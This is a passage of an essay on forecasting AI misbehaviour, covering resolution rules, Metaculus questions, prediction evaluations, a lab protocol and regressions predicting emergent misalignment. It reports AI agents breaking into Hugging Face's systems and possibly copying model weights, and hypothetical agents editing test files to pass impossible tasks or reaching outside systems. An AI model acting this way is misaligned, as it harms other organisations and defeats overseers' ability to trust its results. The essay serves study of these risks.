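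The developer's admission is easier to judge. OpenAI stated that its agents were responsible, and the draft question refers to "AI agents" rather than released products, so it would resolve Yes. If the question covered only released models, the answer would depend on how much GPT-5.6 Sol had contributed, and OpenAI's technical report attributes the intrusion primarily to the internal research model. The weakness of an admission question is that it resolves No if the developer discovers a break-in and keeps quiet.

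The rate question would still be open. The outside investigators found that over half of the agents on the message board joined the attack, far above 1%. But that figure doesn't come from OpenAI, it counts agents rather than runs, and an agent could join the attack without itself gaining access to any system. It also covers only agents involved in one incident, and the model could behave very differently in other ExploitGym runs.

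The rate question also needs a rule for what happens if OpenAI doesn't publish a rate. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that OpenAI will publish one and a 60% chance that the rate, if published, will be at least 1%. If not publishing counts as No, the forecast should be 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%. If it voids the question, the forecast should be 60%. Voiding makes the forecast reflect the behaviour more closely, but a company may be less willing to publish an embarrassing rate, so the 60% applies only to the results it chooses to release.

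### What Metaculus forecasters expected

Metaculus had three questions on this behaviour before the 2026 incidents.

| Event | Date of copy | Crowd forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of independent, unauthorized access before 2033 | October 2024 | 95% | – |
| The same | 2025 | 95% | – |
| The same event before 2025 | December 2024 | 5% | 29 |
| First unauthorized access outside an AI's designated environment | 4 July 2025 | Median 10 July 2028 | 14 |
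| The same | 24 November 2025 | Median 20 November 2028 | 16 |

The forecast for 2033 varied slightly. It was 95% in October 2024, when it was listed beside dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed*, a question about AI cyberattacks, and 91% in another Metaculus copy from that autumn. The before-2025 question was open only from 9 to 10 December 2024, and Metaculus let bots take part, so some of the 29 forecasters may have been bots.

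The crowd considered such an incident almost inevitable, giving it a 95% chance before 2033, but expected it later than it happened. If the Metaculus forecasters of November 2025 saw the risk as constant until April 2027, their 25% chance of a first case by then implies only about 12% by 10 July 2026, when the attack on Hugging Face began. Their median date was three years away in both the July and November 2025 copies from Metaculus, so it had moved later between the two. With so few people taking part, one or two new forecasts could have caused that shift.

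Participation was low even for Metaculus, at 14 or 16 people per question. In a June 2026 copy of its question list, the site had 185 forecasters on whether an AI would beat human professionals in a forecasting tournament, and 70 on a large Chinese order for domestic AI chips. A median from so few people is a weak guide to what experts in general believed.

The July break-in fits the background text of the before-2033 question well, because no human guided the agents towards Hugging Face. It is unclear whether Metaculus has resolved that question or the first-case question since July. The first-case question also needs an exact date, which could be that of the agents' internet access in May or the break-in in July. A resolver would have to decide whether an agent on the open internet has already gained access to "systems outside its designated environment", or whether that requires a break-in.

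Crowds can also expect an event too early. Metaculus' 2023 question *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* was about the first report of someone using an AI agent to do "significant real-world harm". Its 43 forecasters gave a 75% chance of such a report before 13 January 2025. A copy from later in 2025 shows the question still unresolved, either because the harm hadn't happened or because nobody had decided what counted as significant.

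### Asking several questions at once

A question with a single deadline is a poor test of someone who expects an event but is unsure when it will happen. One remedy is to ask the same question with several deadlines. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned, has many questions of this kind. One, about the size of the largest training run, has seven deadlines from 2024 to 2050. The Metaculus questions with deadlines of 2025 and 2033 cover only two dates, eight years apart, so they would have been little help to a company planning its security for 2026.

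Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a break-in by the end of 2026, 25% by the end of 2027 and 45% by the end of 2028. The chances must never fall as the deadline gets later. These figures imply a 20% chance that the first break-in comes in 2028. If none has happened by the end of 2027, the chance for 2028 rises to 0.20/0.75, or about 27%. A break-in before the end of 2026 would resolve all three questions as Yes, so getting all three right is much weaker evidence of skill than getting three unrelated questions right.

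A second kind of set uses several indicators of one hypothesis. If pressure to pass tests makes agents break rules, developers should report edited test files, searches for answer keys, more cheating on unsolved tasks and attacks on scoring systems. Suppose each indicator has a 60% chance of turning up if the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Each indicator that turns up would triple the odds of the hypothesis, and each that doesn't would halve them, so three that do and one that doesn't would multiply the odds by 13.5. This assumes the indicators are independent. If all four depend on the same company's safety report, the set may provide little more information than one question.

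It isn't obvious in advance which indicators are informative. The Manifold question *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* comes from a Forecasting Research Institute study that looked for questions AI experts considered the best indicators of catastrophic risk. Someone with a smaller worry can do the same informally by asking a sceptical colleague which outcome would change their mind.

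Conditional questions are useful when the chance of an event depends heavily on what people do first. The 2023 list includes a question about how likely the first model trained with at least 10 times GPT-4's computing power is to send unauthorized copies of itself across the internet. *AI safety forecasting questions* describes two ways to make this precise. Forecasters could assume a typical amount of safety work and regulation, which is easier to think about, but they may each have a different typical case in mind. They could instead average over all the possibilities, which is clearer in principle but harder to do. For example, a forecaster might think weak controls are 70% likely and strong controls 30% likely, and that the chance of copying is 30% under weak controls and 5% under strong ones. The average is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 22.5%. Publishing the two conditional figures as well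 would help a developer more, because they show how much the forecaster expects strong controls to reduce the risk.

### When the question is narrower than the worry

Most checkable events are only part of what the forecaster is worried about. In their instructions, Bosse and colleagues recommend asking about such an event in place of the broader worry. To ask about a war between China and Taiwan, a writer might ask whether either side will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, because "missile" is much easier to define than "war". The question would then resolve No if there were a blockade without missiles, however serious it was.

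Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* has the same problem. Its criteria require that insiders at the damaged company activated the agent. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't qualify, because Hugging Face's staff hadn't started the agents. OpenAI could count as the damaged company, since its agents also caused an outage of its own package server in early July, but few people would call the outage the serious part of the incident.

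A forecaster can estimate how much a narrow question leaves out. Suppose the worry is that some large developer's agents will break into another organisation within a year, and the forecaster gives this a 40% chance. Suppose too that the developer would admit it publicly a quarter of the time, and that if no such break-in happens, the wording still has a 2% chance of producing a mistaken Yes. The chance of a Yes is then

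0.40 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.112

The forecaster gives the underlying event a probability of 40%, but their forecast on the written question should be about 11%. A reader who sees only the 11% will think the forecaster is much less worried than they are. A Yes would raise the probability of the underlying event to about 89%, while a No would lower it only to about 34%. The forecaster should therefore publish both numbers and explain the difference before the outcome is known, because saying afterwards that the question was too narrow looks like an excuse.

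The same calculation applies to Metaculus' question *Will it be confirmed before 2027*, about whether the agents in the July incident copied any of OpenAI's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). On 9 September 2026, its 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance of confirmation. The chance that the agents copied weights could be higher, because even if they did, it might never be confirmed.

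### Resolution councils

A writer can keep the broader question by appointing a resolution council, a named panel that decides the answer when no published source will settle it. Many entries in *AI safety forecasting questions* resolve by such a council's best estimate. For the July break-in, a council could have read the technical report and the investigators' findings, then ruled on whether the agents had acted "independently".

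The panel needs a standard of proof. In Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, the author wanted evidence that an AI had "directly and unambiguously" caused an incident, and a trader objected that such evidence never exists. The trader suggested that the author promise only a personal opinion, or rely on a database of AI incidents. The criteria for damage to a major company use "preponderance of the evidence", the legal standard meaning more likely than not. This lower standard suits agent incidents better because they usually have several causes.

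A council should publish its members' names, its standard and the purpose of the question before forecasting opens, and the reasons for its decision afterwards. Members who have made forecasts or work for the company concerned should not vote. The voting members may also need access to confidential records. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises to form their own view of the July agents, and a panel with only press reports would have had to guess much of what they learned.

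Judges also make mistakes, and this matters most for rare events. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening and a council rules incorrectly 3% of the time, whether or not it happened. The question would resolve Yes 4.9% of the time, and about 60% of those Yes answers would be wrong. Forecasters would then have to predict the judges' errors as well as the behaviour. Metaculus lets only its own staff resolve questions, which makes rulings more consistent but mostly limits the site to questions its staff can answer quickly.

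When nobody has the information needed to answer a question, a council's ruling is just another opinion. The 2023 list also has a question about how much risk of human extinction comes from the first training run of a given size. According to the list's notes, a council wouldn't necessarily know more about this than the forecasters did.

### Automating the work

Bosse and colleagues built a system that uses language models to write questions and later resolve them. It starts from a seed, which can be any piece of text. For their main test, they used 2,500 news articles and analyses of companies' expected revenue as seeds. An agent with web access turned each seed into several rough questions, 14,073 in total. A second agent added definitions, sources and dates.

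Other agents then checked whether each question was worth forecasting, whether its wording was unambiguous and whether another agent could resolve it. Questions had to get the top rating on all three checks. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,499 questions, about 11% of the drafts.

Months later, three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers. They disagreed on 131 questions, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then helped resolve. An experienced human forecaster resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand. Three of these had no valid answer, and the system had got four wrong. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this sample that about 96% of the questions were usable and that the system resolves about 95% correctly.

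They compare their annulment rate of about 4% with roughly 8% on Metaculus. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 95% interval around their figure runs from 1.1% to 8.4%. Their questions also resolved within about three months, whereas many on Metaculus stay open for years and have more time to become unresolvable.

A usable question may still not be worth asking. Outside forecasters accepted about 75% of a separate set of 149 questions. They judged 17% trivial or uninteresting, and 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

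The system had most trouble confirming that something had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list under particular legal orders. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they couldn't settle it from search results alone. This weakness matters for questions about AI behaviour because a break-in inside a company's own network may leave no public trace for months.

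People still have to check the answers that matter. Resolving a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, even with AI assistance, so checking all 1,499 would take about 325 hours. People also have to choose what to ask about. The test set covered 12 topics, none of which was AI, and the researchers list AI development as future work.

A researcher could supply an informal warning as the seed, but would have to change the instructions. Under the current instructions, the models adjust thresholds until a reasonable forecast falls between 5% and 95%, ideally between 30% and 70%. That is sensible for comparing forecasters on a few hundred questions, but it could exclude the most valuable case for early warning, an event that almost everyone puts at 3% and one person puts at 20%.

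## Resolving forecasts with planned experiments

A laboratory can, with little extra work, ask its own staff to forecast an event by attaching the question to a test it already plans to run. It can do this even for an event that almost everyone puts at 3%, which may be a poor fit for a general set of forecasting questions. Suppose a laboratory plans to give an agent 200 coding tasks, 100 of them impossible, and forbid it to change the test files. Before the run, each staff member could write down the probability that the agent will change a test file on at least 5% of the impossible tasks.

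A planned experiment is usually the easiest way to resolve a forecast about behaviour. The test's written procedure already specifies the model and the tasks, and one more sentence can define what counts as a change. The answer comes within days, from logs the laboratory keeps anyway, so nobody has to wait for a company to disclose an incident. One run can also resolve many forecasts. If 20 people each predict 15 results, the run produces 300 scores, although they aren't independent. Each forecaster gets 15 scores in a week, whereas a question with a 2033 deadline may not resolve for years.

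### Grading a developer's predictions

Alan Chan, of the research organisation GovAI, develops this idea in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*. He calls it a prediction evaluation: someone predicts the results of model tests before anyone runs them, and a judge grades the predictions. His main example is an imagined licensing system, in which a developer needs a regulator's approval to release a high-risk model. It would work like this:

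1. The developer submits the model with the results of its initial tests.
2. The regulator builds a new set of tests on the same kind of task, with more varied inputs.
3. It puts the developer's staff in a monitored room where they can't run the new tests on the model.
4. It describes the new tests to them in detail.
5. For each test, they answer yes or no to whether the model will succeed.
6. Someone runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the answers.

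The monitored room stops the staff from running the tests and reporting what they see. A regulator could go further and describe only some of the tests, hold back some of the initial results, or limit the staff's time, computing power or access to the model. Chan warns against limits so strict that nobody could predict even a well-understood model.

Chan treats accuracy near 50% as a sign that the developer doesn't understand how its model generalises. That standard works only if yes and no answers are about equally common. He also suggests a control group of people who know little more than the model's size and how much computing power went into training it. A developer that predicts worse than this group probably has a poor understanding of its own test results.

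For rare behaviour, the comparison works much better with probabilities than with yes-or-no answers. Suppose a model misbehaves on 10 of 100 tests. The control group gives every test a 10% chance. The developer gives 20 tests it considers risky a 40% chance each and the other 80 a 2.5% chance each, and 8 of the 10 failures are among those 20. If both had to answer yes or no, both would say no every time and get 90% right. With probabilities, the developer's average Brier score is 0.068 and the control group's is 0.090 (lower is better), which shows that the developer could tell which tests were riskier.

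### Chan's doubts

Chan isn't sure that prediction evaluations are worth running, because a developer that doubts its initial tests could run more tests instead. If those also go well, it might be justified in thinking the model is safe, even if some details surprised it. This is a strong objection when tests need few resources and cover most of what users will do. But Chan also notes that real conditions vary too much for anyone to test them all. If a developer accurately predicts the results of a random sample of new tests, that is some reason to trust its expectations about situations it didn't test. And if the developer is going to run the extra tests anyway, asking ten people to spend 15 minutes each predicting the results adds only two and a half hours of work.

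He also wonders whether accuracy varies enough between people to be worth measuring each time. If everyone predicts model behaviour badly, we only need to learn that once.

His other concern is about incentives. Underestimating a dangerous capability can do more harm than overestimating it, so a regulator may want to punish underestimates more. Suppose it uses the Brier score but triples the penalty whenever the harmful result occurs. A forecaster who believes the probability is q then gets the best expected score by reporting

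p = 3q / (1 + 2q)

Someone who believes the probability is 20% gets the best expected score by reporting 43%, so the rule is no longer proper, and the regulator can't tell a worried developer from a strategic one. Chan suggests also grading the reasons behind each prediction, or looking for developers that consistently overestimate across several evaluations. A regulator could instead keep the ordinary Brier score and make cautious decisions, for example by demanding more tests whenever a developer's forecast is above 10%. But a developer that wants its licence quickly would then have a reason to report 9%, so the regulator should also collect forecasts from people with no stake in the release.

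### How well people predict results

For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and had the papers' authors grade what the agents wrote. Before the main runs, the researchers surveyed twelve of their collaborators, who knew how the agents would work but not which questions the agents would get.

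| Possible result | Collaborators' forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Paper earns at least a weak acceptance | Median 30% | The authors rejected both papers |
| Agent takes shortcuts a skilled researcher wouldn't | 10 of 12 said yes | Yes, including experiments too small to support their conclusions |
| Agent gets stuck in errors it can't resolve | 9 of 11 expected it | No, although people had to fix one software bug |
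| Paper has obvious formatting faults | 7 of 11 expected it | Yes, both ran over the page limit |
| Agent cherry-picks its results | 7 of 11 expected it | The researchers found no significant evidence of it |

The collaborators were right about the shortcuts and right to doubt that the papers would be good enough. They were much too pessimistic about the engineering, which the agents handled almost entirely alone. The median forecast of 30% has a Brier score of 0.09, while the one person who said 95% scores 0.90. Only the questions about success asked for a probability, so we can't measure how wrong the nine people who expected unresolvable errors were. The cherry-picking result also depends on how cherry-picking is defined. Some collaborators thought that settling too early on a negative finding was similar to gaming the test, but Kirgis and colleagues used a narrower definition.

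Two papers are too few to judge anyone's skill. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, ran a larger test with 25 researchers in natural language processing. Each question described two research ideas, such as two ways of tricking a model into breaking its rules, and asked which had scored better on a set of benchmarks. Five experts answered each question, spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. Using only the best expert on each topic raised accuracy to 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues chose those experts by their results on the same questions, so this figure overstates their skill.

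A version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on 6,000 past comparisons, plus a tool for finding relevant papers, got 64.4% of the 45 pairs right, seven more pairs than the majority vote. With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 63%. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, which the experts did not attempt, the system reached 77%. The models without extra training scored around 50% or lower, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than random guessing. However, they counted a model's answer as right only if it stayed the same when the two ideas swapped places, so guessing at random each time would have scored 25%.

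Newer models may need less help predicting experimental results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports that models have closed half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction of an experiment's score. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents' forecasts of their own experiments had a Brier score of 0.192, where lower is better. Forecasting the base rate scored 0.240, and averaging the forecasts of six outside AI judges scored 0.179.

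All of this evidence is mainly about whether research succeeds, and predicting whether a model will misbehave may be easier or harder.

### Predictions registered before the results

Several 2026 studies of model behaviour fixed their predictions in advance and reported which ones failed. Before generating any text, *Not One Belief* (2026) registered a prediction that a model's stated confidence would rise when a user argued for a wrong answer, but confidence fell by 0.17. The paper also predicted that a signal inside the model would be a better indicator of whether its answer was right than its stated confidence. The advantage was only 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) lists the outcome of every registered prediction, including several that failed. None of the four remedies it registered passed the tests it had set.

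A list of hits and misses is hard to interpret without probabilities. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) lists 12 exploratory predictions about differences between four models, recorded on 7 March 2026 before the analysis. Eight were right, which is about what the researchers should have expected if they thought each prediction was 65% likely. If they thought each was 90% likely, they should have expected almost eleven and were overconfident.

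In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten AI agents under growing pressure to go along with abuse. Telling more of the agents to act ethically improved an index of the group's behaviour in English but worsened it in Japanese. Fukui hadn't anticipated this reversal, and the main experiment confirmed none of the four hypotheses from his pilot study. A survey beforehand would have shown whether anyone else expected it. His abstract describes all four of the paper's studies as preregistered, but he explains in the text that the first, which found the reversal, was not. Readers therefore have to check when an author registered each prediction.

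*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) comes closest to a numerical forecast of misbehaviour in real use. The researchers predicted how often GPT-5.4 would show different kinds of misbehaviour, and froze the predictions and scoring rules before looking at held-out data from real use. The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the true rates. With a fivefold error, the true rate behind a forecast of one case in 10,000 could be one in 2,000 or one in 50,000. That might be accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, but not to set a precise limit. The predictions also relied on a change to the method made after GPT-5.4's release, so they weren't quite pre-release forecasts.

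In these studies, researchers mostly predicted the results of tests they had designed themselves. To learn what other people expected, they would have had to ask.

### The Social Science Prediction Platform

Social scientists can already collect forecasts of their studies' results on the Social Science Prediction Platform. BITSS, a research-transparency initiative based at Berkeley, launched it during the COVID-19 pandemic with the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt. A research team posts a description of its study and a survey that takes 5 to 15 minutes. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms*, most forecasters are professors and graduate students, but some research teams also want predictions from policymakers or the public.

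Forecasts have to come in before anyone knows the results. In 2026, for example, one team used the platform for a study of unpaid leave at the travel company Trip.com. The platform closed the survey on 30 April, and the one-year pilot started on 1 May. DellaVigna planned for the platform to give researchers the forecasts only after they had gathered their data, which would keep the forecasts from influencing how they ran the study.

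Experimenters gain a record of what their colleagues expected, which they can use to answer a reviewer who calls the result obvious. A finding of no effect is also more interesting if most forecasters predicted a large one. BITSS's first-year review, *Emerging benefits and insights from a year of forecasting*, shows how forecasters can see their own answer beside the average and the result. The platform also pays some of them, and its rules allow it to check that they are researchers, for instance through a university email address or a published paper.

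By June 2026 the platform had 442 active forecasters and had collected 76,313 predictions on 150 studies, about 500 per study. The evidence on accuracy comes from earlier work by DellaVigna and Devin Pope, who compared experts' forecasts with experimental results. The experts were fairly accurate, but highly cited professors did no better than other professors, and PhD students did best. A laboratory that asked only its senior researchers could therefore miss some of its best forecasters.

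### A protocol for a laboratory

A laboratory could adapt this to model tests, with the coding tasks as a first trial:

1. **Register the design.** Name the exact model, the tasks, the number of runs and the date. Write a yes-or-no question for each behaviour, following the usual rules for wording. State how the team chose the tasks and what voids a question. File the design with an outside registry, under embargo if the tests are confidential.
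2. **Collect forecasts.** Ask 10 to 20 people, including junior staff, a few outsiders and a control group that knows only basic facts about the model. Each person works alone, gives a probability and a one-sentence reason for every question, and lists any related results they have seen.
3. **Seal them.** Put all the forecasts in one file, fix its contents with a hash (explained below) and send the hash to someone outside the laboratory before the first run.
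4. **Run the tests.** Follow the registered design and log every departure from it. The people who run and grade the tests shouldn't see the forecasts.
5. **Score.** Open the file, calculate each person's Brier score and compare it with the scores of the median forecast and the control group.
6. **Publish.** Release the design, the forecasts, the results and the departures, whether or not anything surprising happened. Use pseudonyms for staff who want them.

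A hash is a short string that a standard program computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file gives a different string, so anyone who holds the hash can later check that the forecasts are the original ones. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) used this method on 23 August 2026 for a prediction of 0.435, give or take 0.03. Its authors kept the hash in their own project records rather than in an outside registry, so readers have to trust the date. The file should also contain random text, because otherwise someone who knew its layout could discover a single forecaster's answer by hashing every percentage from 0 to 100. The laboratory should announce how many files it has sealed, because a person who seals ten different predictions can later open only the one that came true.

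Suppose the agent changes test files on 9 of the 100 impossible tasks and on 1 of the 100 possible ones, and never tries to reach an outside system. A colleague who had warned that stuck agents break rules might then compare with the median like this:

| Question | Median forecast | Colleague | Result | Median's Brier score | Colleague's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes files on at least 5% of impossible tasks | 10% | 45% | Yes | 0.810 | 0.303 |
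| Changes files on at least 5% of possible tasks | 3% | 5% | No | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Tries to reach a system outside the test | 3% | 20% | No | 0.001 | 0.040 |
| Average | | | | 0.271 | 0.115 |

The colleague did better overall despite one warning that didn't come true. Three questions from one run are weak evidence of skill, but the laboratory could repeat the exercise with every new model. The third question is worth including in any test of agents, even one that, like ExploitGym, is about something else.

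### What can go wrong

The simplest failure is that a forecaster already knows the answer. Laboratories often try out a test before the main run, and the results spread. Kirgis and colleagues had done trial runs on the same two papers, but they surveyed their collaborators before sharing any results. A small laboratory may be unable to do this, so the organisers should separately score people who have seen trial results. Reusing old tests causes the same problem. *Before the Choice* (2026) treated its locked test data as used up after one confirmatory run, and ruled out using it to choose new methods. A laboratory that reuses last year's tasks should likewise assume that some forecasters remember the results.

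A laboratory can also distort forecasters' scores by choosing tests for their surprising results. Suppose it tries 200 prompts and the model misbehaves on 10 of them. It then builds a prediction evaluation from those 10 and another 10 on which the model behaved normally. A forecaster who gives each prompt a 5% chance of misbehaviour would be perfectly calibrated on the original 200, with a Brier score of 0.048 (lower is better). On the selected 20, the same forecasts score 0.453, while someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 and appears to be the better forecaster. The laboratory should draw the tests at random from the full set or tell forecasters how it chose them. Publishing only the evaluations with surprising results would mislead readers in the same way, so an outside registry should list every evaluation before it starts.

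Designs also change after forecasts are in, often for good reasons. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents an extra 24 hours and asked them to rewrite unreadable drafts. Both changes helped the agents, and the authors still rejected the papers, so the forecasts of rejection remain fair to score. If the papers had passed, nobody would have known whether they would have passed under the original rules. Fukui updated one registration twice because he had to substitute models. A substitution like that should void any question about a particular model. The laboratory should keep the original forecasts on record and collect new ones before it runs the replacement.

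## Putting a probability on a hunch

In the invented test of 200 coding tasks, the median forecast gave a 3% chance that an agent would try to reach a system outside the test, and one colleague gave 20%. Someone with a hunch can get to a number like 20% in four steps:

1. Find how often the event has happened in comparable cases.
2. List what makes this case different.
3. Adjust the odds for each difference.
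4. Test the result against a bet.

Suppose the laboratory has run 25 similar tests, and in one of them an agent tried to reach an outside system. The base rate is then 4%, which is odds of 1 to 24. Two things differ this time. Half of the tasks are impossible, and the colleague thinks this triples the odds because stuck agents look for other ways to score. The new model is also much better at hacking, which the colleague thinks doubles them. This gives

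1/24 × 3 × 2 = 1/4

Odds of 1 to 4 are the same as a probability of 20%.

To test a forecast of 20%, the colleague can imagine two tickets, one that pays $100 if an agent tries to reach an outside system and one that pays $100 if the colleague draws the one marked card from a pack of five. If the colleague clearly prefers the first ticket, they believe the chance is above 20% and should raise the forecast, and the odds of the card draw with it, until the choice becomes difficult.

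The base rate depends on which past cases count as comparable. Suppose only five of the 25 earlier tests included impossible tasks, and the one attempt to get out was in one of them. The base rate among those five is 20%, and tripling the odds for impossible tasks would count the same evidence twice. Doubling the odds for the model's hacking skill gives 33%. Both 20% and 33% are reasonable, but they depend on a single past event. With one event in 25 tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%.

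If the event has never happened, the base rate is zero and no multiplication can raise it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* uses a standard remedy, which estimates the rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1) for K events in N cases. No events in 25 tests therefore gives 1.9%.

Some evidence suggests that starting from comparable cases helps. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* summarises a large forecasting study in which trained participants recorded the techniques they used for each prediction. It reports that forecasts using "comparison classes" tended to be more accurate, but better forecasters may simply have used them more often. *Better forecasting* describes training in probabilistic reasoning, including base rates, that improved Brier scores by around 10%. Scenario training helped about as much, so the base rates may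 not have been the reason.

### Overconfidence

Carlini's questionnaire about the future of AI had about 30 questions. For half of them, readers gave the probability of an event, and for the other half they gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Before any of the answers were known, Carlini could tell that readers were overconfident (*AI forecasting retrospective*, 2025).

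One question asked what share of human participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Readers could have entered the full range of 0 to 100, but they gave ranges so narrow that at most half can contain the answer, whatever it turns out to be. A group of calibrated forecasters might have one question like that, but Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AI to take everyone's job and among people who thought it was a fad.

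In a yes-or-no forecast, overconfidence means giving probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. The colleague can check for it by giving a range for each ingredient. Suppose the base rate is between 2% and 8%, impossible tasks multiply the odds by 1.5 to 5, and the model's hacking skill multiplies them by 1 to 3. The low values together give 3%, and the high values give 57%. The colleague can still publish 20%, but shouldn't treat the median forecast of 3% as absurd.

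### Learning the adjustments from past cases

The colleague guessed that impossible tasks triple the odds. With enough past cases, a statistical model can estimate such adjustments instead. Chen and colleagues did this for the hunch that a particular set of training data will make a model misbehave.

Each question in the benchmark combines a model, a dataset and a failure mode, meaning a kind of misbehaviour such as resisting shutdown. The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. Ten datasets each display one fault in one field, such as praising bad ideas in business advice. Six contain harmless questions and answers. The other 16 are samples of real training data, and most have flawed examples mixed in at 10%, 25% or 50%.

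These questions are hard because training on a narrow fault can cause much broader misbehaviour. A model that learns to give deliberately poor coding help may also become more deceptive, and someone reading the coding examples might not expect that.

The researchers count a failure mode as having "emerged" if bad answers to its 200 multiple-choice questions increase significantly (at the 5% level) and by more than harmless training would explain. The second condition matters because, with this many questions, a rise of half a percentage point can be significant. The average rise must therefore exceed a floor:

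floor = μ + Kσ

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rise when the same model trains on the six harmless datasets. The researchers chose K separately for each model so that at most about 5% of harmless training runs would pass by mistake.

Their forecasting system uses four signals, all available before the training:

| Signal | How the researchers measure it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
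| Base rate | How often this failure mode emerged in earlier training runs | +0.96 |
| Coherence | A language model's rating of how consistently the data pushes towards this failure mode | −0.50 |
| Breadth | The dataset's highest coherence rating for any failure mode | +2.40 |
| Prior tendency | How often the model picks the bad answer before the training | −0.19 |

The coherence rating starts as a qualitative judgement. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a report of up to 200 words on any harmful patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report and some of the examples and rates the data from 0 to 100 for each failure mode. The researchers average five such ratings.

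A logistic regression turns the signals into a probability. It adds them up on a logarithmic scale:

ln(odds) = −1.97 + 0.96 × base rate − 0.50 × coherence + 2.40 × breadth − 0.19 × prior tendency

Each signal is measured in standard deviations above or below its average. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds, so the formula is the colleague's hand calculation with weights learned from 2,336 past cases. A case that is average on every signal gets a 12% chance. If the dataset is one standard deviation above average in coherence and breadth, the chance rises to 48%. It becomes 71% if the failure mode is also one standard deviation more common than average, and 26% if the failure mode is one standard deviation less common.

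The negative weight on coherence comes from its overlap with breadth, and doesn't mean that consistently harmful data is safer. Breadth is the highest of the coherence ratings, so the two signals nearly always move together (correlation 0.97), and the regression can offset a lower weight on one with a higher weight on the other. When the researchers dropped coherence and refitted the formula, the forecasts were just as good.

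### Ranking and calibration

The researchers tested the system on 426 new cases, and the answer was yes in 95 of them. The cases paired the five most capable models with nine datasets, and the formula had not learned from any of those models or datasets. A developer is in a similar position when it has results for older models and wants a forecast for a stronger one.

The forecasts were graded with the Brier score and with AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen yes case got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen no case. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The test set has 31,445 pairs of one yes case and one no case (95 × 331), and the combined system put about 80% of them in the right order.

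| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 22% for every case | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Leading language models, asked directly | 0.48–0.65 | – |
| An open model with extra training on the task | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| The failure mode's base rate alone | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| The four signals combined by regression | 0.801 | 0.134 |

Given the same signals as the regression, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well, but its Brier score was worse than that of a constant 22% forecast.

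A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two forecasters rank four events in the same order, and only the first event happens.

| Event | Happened? | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | No | 60% | 15% |
| 3 | No | 50% | 10% |
| 4 | No | 40% | 5% |
| Brier score | | 0.203 | 0.071 |

Both have a perfect AUROC of 1, because each gave the highest probability to the event that happened. But A's probabilities for the other three events were much too high. Forecasting 25% for all four would have scored 0.188, which is better than A's score.

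A forecaster like A still knows something valuable, and past results can correct the numbers. If the events A puts at 50% to 60% turn out to happen one time in ten, a reader can treat A's next 55% as about 10%. This correction requires a record of scored forecasts, which people who give only informal warnings don't have. Because the numbers can be corrected, a researcher who can reliably tell which of two tests is more dangerous shouldn't keep quiet for lack of a good percentage.

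Chen and colleagues conclude that the fitted regression, rather than the signals alone, produces the calibration. The comparison puts GPT-5.6 Sol at a slight disadvantage, because the language models were given the rule for "emerged" but not the numerical floor for each model, while the regression was fitted to labels that reflected those floors. The researchers haven't tested how much of the difference this explains.

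The base rate alone did better than any leading model asked directly, but it only reflects which failure modes are common. If a developer wants to know which of two datasets is more likely to make its model deceptive, the base rate is the same for both, so its AUROC for such comparisons is exactly 0.5. Adding the other three signals raises this to 0.79. Similarly, a base rate for "agents break rules" is little help in choosing between two tests, whereas a specific hunch can add useful information.

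These results don't yet amount to a forecast of harm in real use. All the outcomes come from multiple-choice questions, and filtering training data with the signals made little difference in open-ended conversations. An AI judge rated how concerning GPT-4.1's behaviour was in those conversations on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 2.82 before training, 2.95 after training on the unfiltered data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The gap between the last two is too small to distinguish from chance.

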